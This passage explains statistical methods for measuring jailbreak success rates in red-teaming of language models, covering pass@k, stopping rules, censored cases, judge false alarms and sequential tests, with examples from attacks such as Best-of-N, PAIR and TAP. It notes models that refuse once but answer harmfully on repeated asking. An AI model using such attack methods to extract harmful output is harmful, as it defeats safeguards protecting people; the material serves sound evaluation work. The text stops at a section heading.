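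Testers who want the average chance per attempt would do better to use the first-attempt rate, which is unbiased under either stopping rule but uses only one result from each case. If they set no cap and stop at the second success instead of the first, they could also use $1/(N-1)$, which is unbiased, where $N$ is the attempt on which the second success came.

Combining the two rules is often more practical. Testers can make three attempts on every case, even if one succeeds, and then continue only with the unbroken cases until they break or reach the cap. The first three attempts give an unbiased attempt-level rate, and the whole record gives the share of cases broken within any number of attempts up to the cap. With the half-easy, half-hard cases and a cap of 10, this takes 6.4 attempts per case on average, compared with 5.8 for stopping at the first success and 10 for fixed attempts.

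### Estimating the rate within k from a longer record

Testers who make a fixed number of attempts on each case can use all of them to estimate the rate of at least one success within a smaller number, $k$. The pass@k formula described earlier, which Chen and colleagues introduced for Codex, gives this estimate as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ for $c$ successes in $n$ completed attempts. If a case has two successes in ten attempts and $k = 5$, 56 of the 252 ways to pick five attempts contain no success, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or 77.8%. Testers average these estimates over the cases to get the rate for the campaign.

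The estimate is unbiased because any five of the ten independent attempts are as good a sample as the first five, and the formula averages over every possible choice of five. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler method of estimating the chance per attempt as $2/10$ and calculating $1 - 0.8^5$, which gives 67.2%, is biased downward. The ten attempts may contain too few or too many successes by chance, but these errors do not cancel, because underestimating the chance per attempt lowers the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

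The gain in precision depends on having many more attempts ($n$) than $k$, which is why *Beyond Pass@k* requires $n$ to be reasonably large relative to $k$. When $k$ equals $n$, the formula only shows whether the case broke at all. Extra attempts cannot make up for a small set of cases. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of Best-of-N attacks, applies the same formula to 10,000 altered versions of each prompt. With enough attempts, the share of unbroken prompts in a finite set depends almost entirely on the hardest one.

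Testers should not apply the formula to a record that ends at its first success. Such a record always has $c = 1$, so for $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $1/N$, which has the bias described above. Testers can instead count the cases that broke within $k$ attempts.

#### More attempts than the testers made

The formula is undefined when $k$ exceeds $n$, so testers who made ten attempts on each case need a statistical model to estimate the success rate within 1,000. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that the cases' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the distribution to the number of successes and attempts on each case, then use it to calculate the expected success rate within $k$ attempts. In their comparisons, this predicted the results of much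 longer runs better than the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the rates.

The method allows the number of attempts to vary between cases. It also works when testers stop at the first success, because the probability of nine failures followed by a success is the same whether or not they planned to stop there. Kazdan and colleagues recommend giving hard cases more attempts. A case with a 25% chance of breaking on each attempt and one with a 75% chance will both almost certainly break within 100 attempts, so telling them apart adds little to the estimate. The estimate depends mainly on how many cases have a chance close to zero. Kazdan and colleagues found large gains from this allocation in some artificial data sets, but could not easily isolate its effect in real ones.

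Extrapolation is still risky, because the result depends on cases that nobody has broken. After 1,000 failures on a case, testers cannot tell whether the chance of success per attempt is one in 5,000 or one in a million, so the forecast depends on the assumed curve. Hughes and colleagues predicted success rates at 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final rates, which they attribute partly to assuming that unbroken requests would never break. In a revised method, they assigned these requests a small chance of breaking.

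#### Attackers who learn, and attempts that repeat each other

The pass@k formula ignores the order of the attempts, so it does not work for an attacker who learns from each failure. Suppose such an attacker fails eight times and then succeeds on attempts 9 and 10. With two successes in ten attempts, the formula again gives a 77.8% chance of success within five attempts, but this attacker had no successes in the first five. An attacker who starts with the best ideas and then runs out may instead succeed on attempts 1 and 2 only. The formula still gives 77.8%, which is too low because the case broke within five attempts.

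Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method for this reason, and Nguyen and colleagues give the same warning about the formula $1-(1-p)^k$. With a learning attacker, testers should keep the attempts in their original order and report the share of cases that broke within $k$ attempts. To measure how much the result depends on luck, they can run the whole attack several times on each case, erasing the attacker's memory between runs. The complete runs are then independent draws, so the pass@k formula applies to them. For example, two successful runs out of ten would give an estimated 77.8% chance of at least one success in five runs.

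Attempts can also be too similar. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), another study of Best-of-N, points out that the formula is always correct for the stored responses but describes an attacker only if those responses came from different attempts. In one part of the experiment, a single attempt had been replicated many times. Each response was genuine, so reading them individually would not have revealed the problem. Testers can avoid it by checking that either the prompts or the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

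### Cases that testers abandoned early

Testers often give up on an unbroken case before the cap because the budget runs short or the case looks hopeless. These cases are censored, a familiar problem in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death.

Suppose a campaign has ten cases and a cap of ten attempts per case. Three cases break within the first five attempts. The testers then drop four of the seven unbroken cases and continue with the other three, one of which breaks before the cap. Counting four broken cases out of ten gives 40%, which assumes that none of the dropped cases would have broken. If all four would have broken, the rate would be 80%. Leaving out the dropped cases gives 4 out of 6, or 67%, but this ignores that they survived five attempts.

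The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 and which *Deep Survival Analysis* (2016) describes as one of the two traditional ways of estimating a survival distribution. *Too much information* (2022) uses it for a similar problem in computer science, where researchers stop a program that solves logic puzzles before it has finished. Let $r_t$ be the number of cases that are unbroken and still under attack just before attempt $t$, and let $d_t$ be the number that break on that attempt. The estimated rate within $k$ is

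$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{d_t}{r_t}\right).$$

Each factor is the share of the remaining cases that survive attempt $t$. In the example, the factors for the first five attempts multiply to $7/10$, regardless of when the three successes occurred. After that, one of the three remaining cases breaks, which adds a factor of $2/3$. The estimated share of unbroken cases is $7/10 \times 2/3$, or 46.7%, so the estimated success rate within ten attempts is 53.3%.

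In effect, the method assumes that the four dropped cases would have broken at the same rate as the three others, one of which broke. This adds 1.33 broken cases to the four observed, for a total of 5.33 out of ten. If testers drop no case before the cap, the method gives the ordinary rate within $k$. It does not require the chance of success to be the same for every case or every attempt, so testers can also use it when attackers learn from their failures.

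The method requires that the dropped cases were as likely to break later as those the testers kept. This is plausible if a server failed, or if the budget ran out while the testers were going through the cases in random order, but not if they dropped the cases that looked hardest. If the agent had refused every attempt on the four dropped cases and would have kept refusing, the true rate is 40% and the corrected rate of 53.3% is too high. If the testers instead hand their most promising cases to a specialist team and treat them as dropped, the remaining cases are harder than average and the corrected rate is too low.

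Testers who can't take every case to the cap can make the assumption true by choosing at random which ones to continue. After five attempts, they would draw three of the seven unbroken cases. To make fewer attempts on cases that look hopeless, they can continue with a random quarter of those, counting each one four times, and take all the more promising cases to the cap.

Even with random selection, the estimate may be very imprecise. In the example, the estimate of breaks after attempt 5 depends on only three cases. The overall estimate would have been 30% if none of them had broken and 76.7% if two had.

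Testers can make the correction only if they record the attempt on which each case ended and why. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with attack rates are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the logs are very detailed. They had to run new experiments for their own study because the existing logs were insufficient.

### Measuring effort

The success rate within 100 attempts is the same whether cases break on the first attempt or the hundredth, so testers often also report how many attempts it took to break a case. If they average over only the broken cases, the result is too low, because the cases that need the most attempts are most likely to be missing.

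In the campaign with equal numbers of easy and hard cases and a cap of 10, the broken cases, almost all of them easy, took 2.3 attempts on average. Without a cap, an easy case would take 2 attempts on average and a hard one 100, for an overall average of 51. Averaging only over broken cases can even make a better defence look worse. If the developer fixed the hard cases so that they never broke, the average would fall from 2.3 to 2.0.

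In He and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, counting the calls spent on unbroken requests changes which attack looks more efficient. GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly modifies existing jailbreak prompts, broke 15% of the requests, and Best-of-N broke 54.5%. The published averages imply that GPTFuzzer needed about 21 calls for each request it broke and Best-of-N about 34, which makes GPTFuzzer look more efficient. Including the calls spent on unbroken requests, GPTFuzzer made about 590 calls for every request it broke and Best-of-N about 120.

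He et al. avoid the problem by counting each unbroken request as 100 calls, the full cap. This gives averages of 88.1 calls for GPTFuzzer and 64.2 for Best-of-N. These averages measure the effort spent under the cap, but still understate how many calls it would take to break every request. The same method would give an average of 5.8 attempts in the half-easy, half-hard campaign.

A median can include unbroken cases, since it only requires knowing that they take longer than the cap. In the same campaign, the median over all cases is 5 attempts, no matter when the remaining cases would break. If fewer than half the cases break, testers can report that the median is above the cap. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports a median number of queries to the first success, but only over requests with at least one success. In the example, that restriction would reduce the median from 5 to 2.

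Survival analysis is another way to summarize the results. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illegal tasks, plots the share of cases broken within each number of attack strategies and reports the area under the curve. Cases that break early add more to the area than cases that break late, and unbroken cases add nothing. Two attacks with the same final success rate can therefore score differently if one breaks cases with fewer strategies.

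Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead reduce the credit for late successes. A success on the first call counts as 1, and one that uses the whole budget counts as 0.8. They recommend reporting this score next to the ordinary success rate, which is sensible because the size of the deduction is arbitrary. The score also depends on whether the testers stopped at the first success. For PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal, the adjusted scores against three models are 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, exactly 80% of the ordinary rates of 17%, 31% and 60%. Every success therefore received the largest deduction. Menon and Cheng mention that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their experiments, so its scores don't show how early the successes came.

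## How judge errors interact with stopping at the first success

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right. In practice, a judge sometimes raises a false alarm by marking a harmless response as a successful attack. If it does so for a share $f$ of harmless responses, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ attempts on a secure case is

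$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

With $f = 1\%$, this is 9.6% within 10 attempts, 39.5% within 50 (an example Nguyen and colleagues also use) and 63.4% within 100. A judge that is right about 99% of harmless responses would therefore mark almost two thirds of secure cases as broken in a campaign capped at 100 attempts. To keep that share under 5%, the judge could flag no more than about one harmless response in 2,000. The attempt-level rate is much less sensitive to these errors. If testers make all 100 attempts on every secure case, the same judge's errors raise that rate from zero to 1%.

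Testers who make all 100 attempts and count a case as broken if the judge flags any of them get the same 63%, so stopping at the first flagged response does not cause this accumulation. But testers who make every attempt can correct the figure later by checking every flagged response, whereas those who stopped early have no attempts after the false alarm to check.

False alarms also make up a growing share of flagged responses as the attempts go on. In the earlier campaign, half the cases have a 50% chance of breaking per attempt and half have a 1% chance. If the judge catches every success and flags 1% of harmless responses, 3% of the flags on the first attempt are false. On the tenth attempt 47% are false, because nearly all the easy cases have already broken. Successes recorded on later attempts therefore need more checking. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes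 the same effect in programming tasks, where tests sometimes accept faulty code. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports it for mathematics problems, after human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic checker had accepted.

The judge's error rate can also differ between the systems under test. Hughes and colleagues graded responses by hand and found that their judge's false-positive rate was 1% for GPT-4o and 43% for a model with a defence called circuit breaking. These are probably shares of the flagged responses, since a judge that flagged 43% of all harmless responses would mark nearly every request as broken within ten attempts. Circuit breaking trains a model to produce meaningless text when a request is unsafe, and Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues warn in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) that such text may make judges less accurate. Without a correction, the defended model would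 look easier to break than it is.

### When the errors are correlated

Suppose the judge still flags 1% of harmless responses overall, but makes all its mistakes on one case in ten, where it flags 10% of responses. Within 100 attempts, it wrongly flags at least one response in nearly all of those cases, so 10% of secure cases look broken instead of 63%. If it always errs on one case in a hundred and never on the rest, the figure is 1% however many attempts the testers make.

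Correlated errors accumulate more slowly than independent ones but are harder to remove, because asking the same judge again tends to produce the same mistake. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of wrong answers each have a 5% chance of being accepted by the judge, and the other 60% each have a 75% chance. A single call accepts 47% of the wrong answers on average. A majority vote over many calls accepts 60%, because it almost always rejects the first group and accepts the second.

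Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Scanners Lie* that disagreements between judges cluster by type of attack. They compared the judges in Garak, an open-source testing program, with a language model judging the same responses to Garak's attacks. Disagreement ranged from about 1% in one attack category to 97% in another, and exceeded 5% in 22 of the 25 categories. They checked the verdicts with a second language model, which they compared with human labels on 200 responses. Seven of the second model's ten false alarms came from two categories, encoded text and terminal control codes.

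Attack software with access to the judge's scores can create a different kind of dependence by revising its prompts towards whatever the judge scores highly. False alarms could then accumulate faster than the formula predicts. This is plausible, but the data from Schwinn and colleagues do not establish it. They tracked responses over the course of several attacks and found no consistent rise in either the judges' scores or the harmfulness assessed by human labellers.

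### A hundred repeats of the same request

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the judge matters when there are many attempts. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 requests 100 times, without changing the wording, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software.

| Judge | Requests counted as broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
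| Language model scoring the content | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

In the main experiment, with one response per request, the check for refusal phrases found no successes among the same 50 requests. With 100 responses per request, every request had at least one response without a listed refusal phrase.

The difference between 100% and 50% arises partly because the first judge counts any response without a refusal as a success. The 100% figure still misleads a reader who wants to know about harmful answers. The 42% suggests that the strictest automated judge was wrong on about 4 of the 25 requests it counted as successes, but the person who checked them used subjective criteria. Even so, the experiment supports the conclusion that some requests the model refuses once will get a harmful answer if someone keeps asking.

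The procedure also changed which attack looked best. The translation attack described earlier ranked first of eight under the check for refusal phrases and last under the strictest judge. In many of its apparent successes, the model merely translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 31 of the 50 final responses they read from one model, Vicuna.

A second reversal came from changing the number and arrangement of attempts while keeping the same judge. On Vicuna, an attack that rephrases the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and DeepInception, which uses a science-fiction story, succeeded on 32%. The rephrasing attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had a single response. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rephrasing attack to one search and gave DeepInception five responses, the rephrasing attack's rate fell to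 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. They changed both the number of searches and the number of responses, so the result does not show which mattered more.

### Choosing the score at which to stop

Some judges return a score between 0 and 1, so testers have to choose the score at which to stop. A low threshold ends cases on doubtful responses, while a high one makes testers continue after an attempt has already succeeded.

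Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, measured this trade-off with 100 requests and five open-weight models. One judge guides their attack and determines when it stops. The published result comes only from two other judges, which score the final response. The table gives the success rate according to one of these two, the HarmBench classifier.

| Stopping threshold | Success rate | Average queries per request |
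|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 87.8% | 8.9 |
| 0.8 | 90.6% | 13.0 |
| 0.9 | no higher | 22.3 |

At the 0.5 threshold, some searches stopped at a response that the final judge rejected, although a longer search would have produced one it accepted. These false alarms lowered the reported success rate. When the same judge both stops the search and scores the result, as in the calculation that gave 63%, false alarms raise the rate instead.

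Tan and colleagues ran the searches with a threshold of 0.9 and used the logs to work out the results for lower thresholds, since a search that continues to 0.9 includes every point at which a lower threshold would have ended it. Testers who stopped at 0.5 could not work out the results for 0.9, so a small pilot with a strict threshold is a good way to choose which threshold to use.

In this study, a strict threshold increased the number of queries but did not reduce the number of successes, because the highest-scoring response from a search that never reached the threshold still went to the final judges. A strict threshold would also reduce the success rate in a campaign that counts such searches as failures.

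### Reviewing only the apparent successes

Testers who distrust their judge often have people, or a better judge, check the responses it flagged. Suppose they attack 100 cases and stop each one at the first flagged response. Sixty cases stop this way, and reviewers confirm the flag in 40 of them. The testers report a success rate of 40%.

That figure is a lower bound. The other 20 flagged cases stopped at a false alarm with attempts unused, and some might have broken on a later attempt. If the judge missed no successes, the true rate lies between 40% and 60%. If it did miss some, the 40 cases it never flagged may include more broken ones, which a review of flagged responses would not find.

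Testers could treat the 20 cases as censored at the attempt that raised the false alarm and apply the Kaplan–Meier method. This works only if false alarms are unrelated to how close a case is to breaking. Judges probably err more often on responses that partly comply, and the cases that produce such responses are probably closer to breaking, so the corrected rate would tend to be too low.

Schwinn and colleagues correct success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged responses that people judged harmful. In the example this gives 60% × 2/3, or 40%, the same lower bound. On one small model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks they compared before the correction and the lowest after it. False alarms clearly explain much of the original ranking. But the correction probably lowers the rate too much for an attack that can produce several flagged responses to the same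 request, since any one of them may be really harmful.

Missed successes can outnumber false alarms. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labelled 600 responses, including many that the automated judges had not flagged. The judges had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Together with their overall accuracy of 89%, these rates imply about 8 false alarms and 58 missed jailbreaks. Reviewers who checked only the flagged responses would have found the false alarms but none of the missed jailbreaks.

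#### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reviewed every apparent success in a large campaign against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1. During each attack, a language model scored the responses, and the software used the scores to steer the search and decide when to stop. Five other models then judged each flagged response, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak if at least four agreed.

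The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of flagged responses, depending on the attack and the model. The lowest share was for PAIR against Opus 4.8, where it confirmed 333 successes in 4,346 searches, a published rate of 7.7%. If those 333 were 15.5% of the flagged responses, the scorer had flagged about 2,150 searches, or 49%. As in the example, the rate without false stops lies between 7.7% and 49%, even if the scorer missed nothing. The upper figure is unrealistic because it assumes that every search stopped on a rejected response would have succeeded if it had continued, but the review cannot establish where in that range the rate lies.

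Franco calls his rates lower bounds because the panel never saw successes that the scorer missed. The highest confirmation share was for TAP against Fable 5.1, where the panel confirmed 93.8% of flagged responses. This could mean that the scorer was accurate, or that it flagged only blatant successes and missed the rest.

Unused attempts also affect the comparison between models. With TAP, the published rates are 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1. The panel rejected about 560 flagged responses from Opus 4.8 and about 45 from Fable 5.1, so if the unused attempts had been run, the rates could have been anywhere from 8.5% to 15.7% for Opus 4.8 and from 8.8% to 9.3% for Fable 5.1. If further attempts had succeeded in one in eight of the rejected Opus 4.8 cases, Opus 4.8 would have had the higher rate whatever happened in the Fable 5.1 cases. Franco also changed the attacking model and,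 for TAP, the scorer between the two campaigns, which is another reason not to treat the models as equally secure.

### Correcting the rate

The most direct fix is to resume a case after a false alarm. In the example, testers would continue each of the 20 rejected cases up to its original cap, reviewing any further responses the judge flags. If 7 of the 20 cases break, the rate is 47%, and no case is left unresolved because of a false alarm. An attacker that learns from earlier attempts has to continue from its saved history. The extra reviewing is manageable when false alarms are rare, since a judge that flags 1% of harmless responses produces about one false alarm per 100 attempts on a secure case.

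Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each case before stopping. This has a similar effect and lets reviewers do all their work at the end, but it is less certain to settle a case, because the collected responses may all be false alarms.

To find missed successes, reviewers need a random sample of what the judge did not flag. For a rate within $k$, they should sample whole cases instead of single responses. Suppose a sample of single responses suggests that 1% of the unflagged responses are successes. In 40 unflagged cases of 100 attempts each, that is about 40 missed successes, which could all come from one case or from 40 different ones. If reviewers instead read every response in 10 of the 40 cases, chosen at random, and find a missed success in one, they can estimate that about 4 of the 40 had broken, though with a wide margin of error. The resumed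 cases that never broke need the same check.

Reviewers also have to read the full responses, because about a fifth of the confirmed successes Franco read opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content.

A separate final judge prevents an attack from scoring well just because it has adapted to the judge that steers it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using one but could not fully follow this advice. Their strictest judge used the same language model that wrote the prompts for a persuasion-based attack. Under this judge, that attack had the highest success rate of the eight, 52.7%, compared with only 6.7% under the classifier. The shared model may have contributed to the difference, although the two judges also define success differently.

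Testers can also require a second judge to confirm each flagged response before a case stops. If the second judge repeats one in ten of the first judge's false alarms, the share of secure cases wrongly marked within 100 attempts falls from 63% to 9.5%. If it repeats half of them, the share is still 39%. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong according to human labels. A second judge therefore helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first judge's, which testers can check by comparing both judges with human labels on the same responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six judges, reports the false-alarm rate and the share of successes found separately. Testers need both figures, because requiring a second judge to agree can remove false alarms but also adds chances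 to miss a real success.

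## When to end the campaign, and what a result of zero shows

Testers also need a rule for ending the whole campaign. They may stop after a planned number of attempts, when time or money runs out, after a set number of successes, when the result looks good enough, or when attacks no longer reveal anything new. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they make one attempt on each case and draw the cases at random, so that every attempt has the same chance of success, independently of the others.

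### Which endings bias the rate

An estimate is unbiased if it would equal the true rate on average over many repetitions of the campaign. With a fixed number of attempts, successes divided by attempts is unbiased. Stopping when time or money runs out is nearly as good, as long as the budget does not depend on the results. A small bias can arise if successful attacks take longer than failed ones. If 10% of attempts succeed and take three minutes while the rest take one, the attempt still running at the deadline has a 25% chance of succeeding, so testers should let it finish and count it. The bias can be larger if a manager pays for another week because the first one produced no successes.

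Ending at a set number of successes biases the plain rate upward, because the last attempt is always a success. If the fifth success comes on attempt 40, the plain rate is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a correction in 1945. For a campaign that ends at success number $r$ on attempt $n$, the unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{r-1}{n-1} = \frac{4}{39} = 10.3\%.$$

Haldane's formula leaves out the final attempt because the stopping rule fixed its result in advance. The other 39 attempts contain four successes, and every order of those results is equally likely, so the chance that the first attempt succeeded is 4 in 39. The first attempt on its own gives an unbiased estimate. Haldane's formula is also unbiased, and it uses the whole record.

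The formula $1/(N-1)$, given earlier for stopping a case at its second success, is the same correction with $r = 2$. The correction matters less as $r$ grows. With a true rate of 10%, the plain rate averages 25.6% for campaigns that stop at the first success, as calculated earlier, 12.1% for those that stop at the fifth, and 10.2% for those that stop at the fiftieth. If the campaign also has a cap on attempts and reaches it first, testers can report the plain rate, and the procedure as a whole stays unbiased.

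Stopping when the result looks good enough is harder to correct for, because other people may not know what result the testers would have accepted. Suppose the true attack success rate is 5%, and a developer stops after 20 attempts if none have succeeded but otherwise continues to 100. The developer has a 36% chance of stopping early and reporting 0%. When the developer continues, the reported rate averages 5.6%, because at least one of the first 20 attempts succeeded. The average over all reports is 3.6%. If a company selling attack software stopped when the early rate was high, it would tend to overstate the true rate.

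Stopping for lack of new findings also tends to lower the measured attack success rate, because the campaign always ends with a run of unproductive attempts. This stopping rule is better suited to finding flaws than to measuring how often attacks succeed.

### Looking at the results more than once

Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of a false claim. Suppose a developer wants to claim that fewer than 5% of attempts succeed and accepts a 5% risk of being wrong. The table shows five tests, each of which would support the claim on its own. The last two columns give the chance that a system with a true rate of exactly 5% passes.

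| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing this test alone | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 11.7% |

A developer who chooses one row in advance takes the intended risk, but starting with the first row and moving to the next after each failure more than doubles that risk, even though each test seems correct on its own. If there were no limit on the number of looks at the results, the system would eventually pass.

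For five evenly spaced looks at a continuous measurement, each tested at the 5% level, the risk of a false positive is usually given as about 14%. *The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)*, a guide for veterinary researchers, gives 23%, which is $1 - 0.95^5$. That formula would be right for five separate sets of data, but here each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree and the risk grows more slowly.

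#### Planned looks

The simplest remedy is to plan the looks and divide the permitted risk among them. With five looks at 1% each, the overall risk cannot exceed 5%, but a clean result at the first look requires 90 attempts instead of 59. Clinical trials often use more efficient schemes, which account for the data the looks share.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a way to decide when to stop without a fixed schedule. Testers first plan a test of a set size. After each observation, they calculate the probability that this test would end in a positive result if the remaining data came from a system for which that result would be false. They stop once the probability is high enough. If the planned test has a 4% risk of a false positive and testers stop when the calculated probability reaches 80%, the overall risk is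 at most $4\%/0.8$, or 5%.

#### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a different method, which compares two specific rates after every attempt. Suppose the testers want to decide between an attack rate of 2% and one of 10%. They start with a score of 1 and multiply it by $0.98/0.90$ after each failed attack and by $0.02/0.10$ after each success. They stop when the score reaches 19, which favours the lower rate, or falls to $1/19$, which favours the higher one. With these limits, the risk of choosing wrongly is about 5% in either direction.

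A campaign ends after 35 attempts if none succeed, or after two if both succeed. It takes about 19 failed attempts to offset one success. The test saves attempts by stopping early when the evidence is clear, but its error rates apply to the two success rates the testers named. If the true success rate is 5%, neither of the test's two possible answers is correct.

The guarantee also depends on using the test in the setting Wald designed it for. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adapts it to a different task, stopping the sampling of answers from a language model once one answer has a clear lead. The adapted test worked well in practice, but Wald's error guarantee did not hold, so the paper also develops a rule with its own guarantee.

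#### Limits that hold at any stopping time

Testers can also use a rule that lets them stop at any time. The rule can be pictured as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the attack success rate is below 5%. Each failed attack multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and each successful one multiplies it by 0.05. If the true rate is 5% or higher, the gambler does not gain on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The testers can therefore check after every attempt and claim a rate below 5% once the gambler has $20.

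Reaching $20 takes 62 attempts if none succeed, only three more than the fixed plan. A single success would cost the gambler 95% of the money, and recovering it would take another 61 failed attempts. Smaller bets lose less after a success but take longer to reach $20 if every attempt fails.

Repeating the calculation for every possible rate gives an upper limit after each attempt. Limits that have a 95% probability of all being correct are called a confidence sequence. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide when to stop checking a model's answers for errors. Sampling ends once the whole interval lies above or below the error rate the user will tolerate.

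These methods keep the claim that the rate is below a limit valid, but the observed rate can still be biased. A campaign that stopped early on a good result should therefore report the interval along with the rate.

### The evidence from medical trials

Medicine has the best-studied cases of stopping because of a good result. Researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment appears to work and withholding it from the control group no longer seems ethical. If the apparent benefit is partly luck, the published effect will be too large.

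*The orthopaedic trauma literature*, a review of surgical trials, summarises a survey by Montori and colleagues of 143 trials that stopped early for benefit. On average, the trials had recruited 63% of the planned patients. Half had recorded 66 or fewer outcome events, such as deaths. The median reported reduction in risk was 47%, and reported effects were larger in trials with fewer events.

Large effects could also be real, since a very good drug gives researchers a reason to stop early. Bassler and colleagues (2010) therefore compared 91 of these trials with 424 that had asked the same questions but had not stopped early. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the study's protocol, describes the plan to match trials by patients, treatments and outcomes. On average, the relative risk in the trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found that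 a treatment cut the risk of death by 20% (a relative risk of 0.80), the stopped trials would typically have found a cut of 43% (a relative risk of 0.57).

Several statisticians objected that the comparison group was biased too. In the example of the developer who looked after 20 attempts, the campaigns that stopped reported 0% and those that continued reported 5.6% on average, when the true rate was 5%. Comparing the two groups exaggerates the error in the first, because removing the campaigns that happened to find nothing raises the average of the rest. Pooling the successes and attempts from both groups would give about 5% over many campaigns.

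Trials stopped early still tend to exaggerate the benefit, but 0.71 is probably not an accurate measure of the exaggeration. For attack campaigns, the warning applies most strongly when testers stopped after few or no successes, because chance then affects the rate most.

### Whether the stopping rule changes what the data say

Statisticians also disagree about whether the stopping rule should matter once the data are in. Suppose two teams each report 5 successes in 40 attempts. Team A had planned 40 attempts, while team B had planned to stop at the fifth success. For an attack rate $p$, the probability of the result is

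$$\binom{40}{5}p^5(1-p)^{35} \quad\text{for team A, and}\quad \binom{39}{4}p^5(1-p)^{35} \quad\text{for team B.}$$

The two expressions differ only in a constant that does not involve $p$, so according to the likelihood principle, the results provide the same evidence about the attack rate. Bayesian statisticians, who start with a view of which rates are plausible and update it with the data, get the same answer for both teams. If they start by treating all rates as equally plausible, the posterior mean is 14.3%.

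Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would be wrong if the campaign were repeated, so they need to know what the testers would have done if the results had been different. The usual 95% upper limit is the highest success rate at which a result this low would occur at least 5% of the time. For team A, "this low" means five or fewer successes in 40 attempts, which gives a limit of 24.5%. For team B, it means needing at least 40 attempts to reach five successes, which gives a limit of 22.0%. Only team B could therefore claim a rate below 23%.

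Supporters of the likelihood principle find this absurd, because both teams saw the same results and a plan that did not affect the attempts cannot be evidence about the agent. Frequentists reply that ignoring the plan lets a tester keep going until the data look favourable and then present them as an ordinary sample.

The Bayesian answer to that worry is partly convincing. After 20 attempts without a success, a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible puts the 95% upper limit at 13.3%, whether or not the developer had planned to stop there. This does not prove that the rate is zero. The protection also depends on the starting assumptions. If they are too favourable to the developer's system, stopping at a convenient moment can make false claims more common.

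Both sides need the complete record. If testers stop because an unreported pilot has already broken the agent, the published attempts omit the reason for stopping, and neither method can correct the result. A report that gives the stopping rule and every attempt lets readers use whichever method they accept.

### When attacks stop revealing new flaws

Testers often end a search for flaws when they keep finding the same ones. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new flaw. If 4 of 200 attempts each revealed a flaw that no other attempt revealed, that chance is about 4 in 200, or 2%. The estimate uses flaws seen only once because they suggest there are others that the testers narrowly missed.

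The ordinary estimate is not valid if testers check it repeatedly and stop when it looks low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adapting the gambler's bet. The gambler now bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some threshold. That chance falls as testing goes on, so early bets usually lose. To keep those losses from delaying the end of the test, the method divides the money among many gamblers who start at different times.

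Li and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of 5,001 sessions with coding agents. They grouped the failures into 538 types and drew sessions from this fixed collection, so they could calculate the true chance of a new failure at every step. That chance began at about 15%, and showing that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, assuming people labelled every one correctly. When a cheaper automatic judge did most of the labelling, the most economical version needed 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. The upper limit stayed above the true value throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated runs, compared with the guaranteed 95%.

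These sessions resemble ordinary use more than a determined attack. The guarantee requires random draws from the tasks the system will face, or a known relationship between those tasks and the ones the testers choose. A red team that follows up promising leads meets neither condition. The answer also depends on how finely the testers divide failures into types, since they stop finding new types sooner when the categories are broad. Li and colleagues add that the method counts a trivial new failure and a catastrophic one equally, so a low chance of new failures does not mean the possible harm is small.

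### A result of zero

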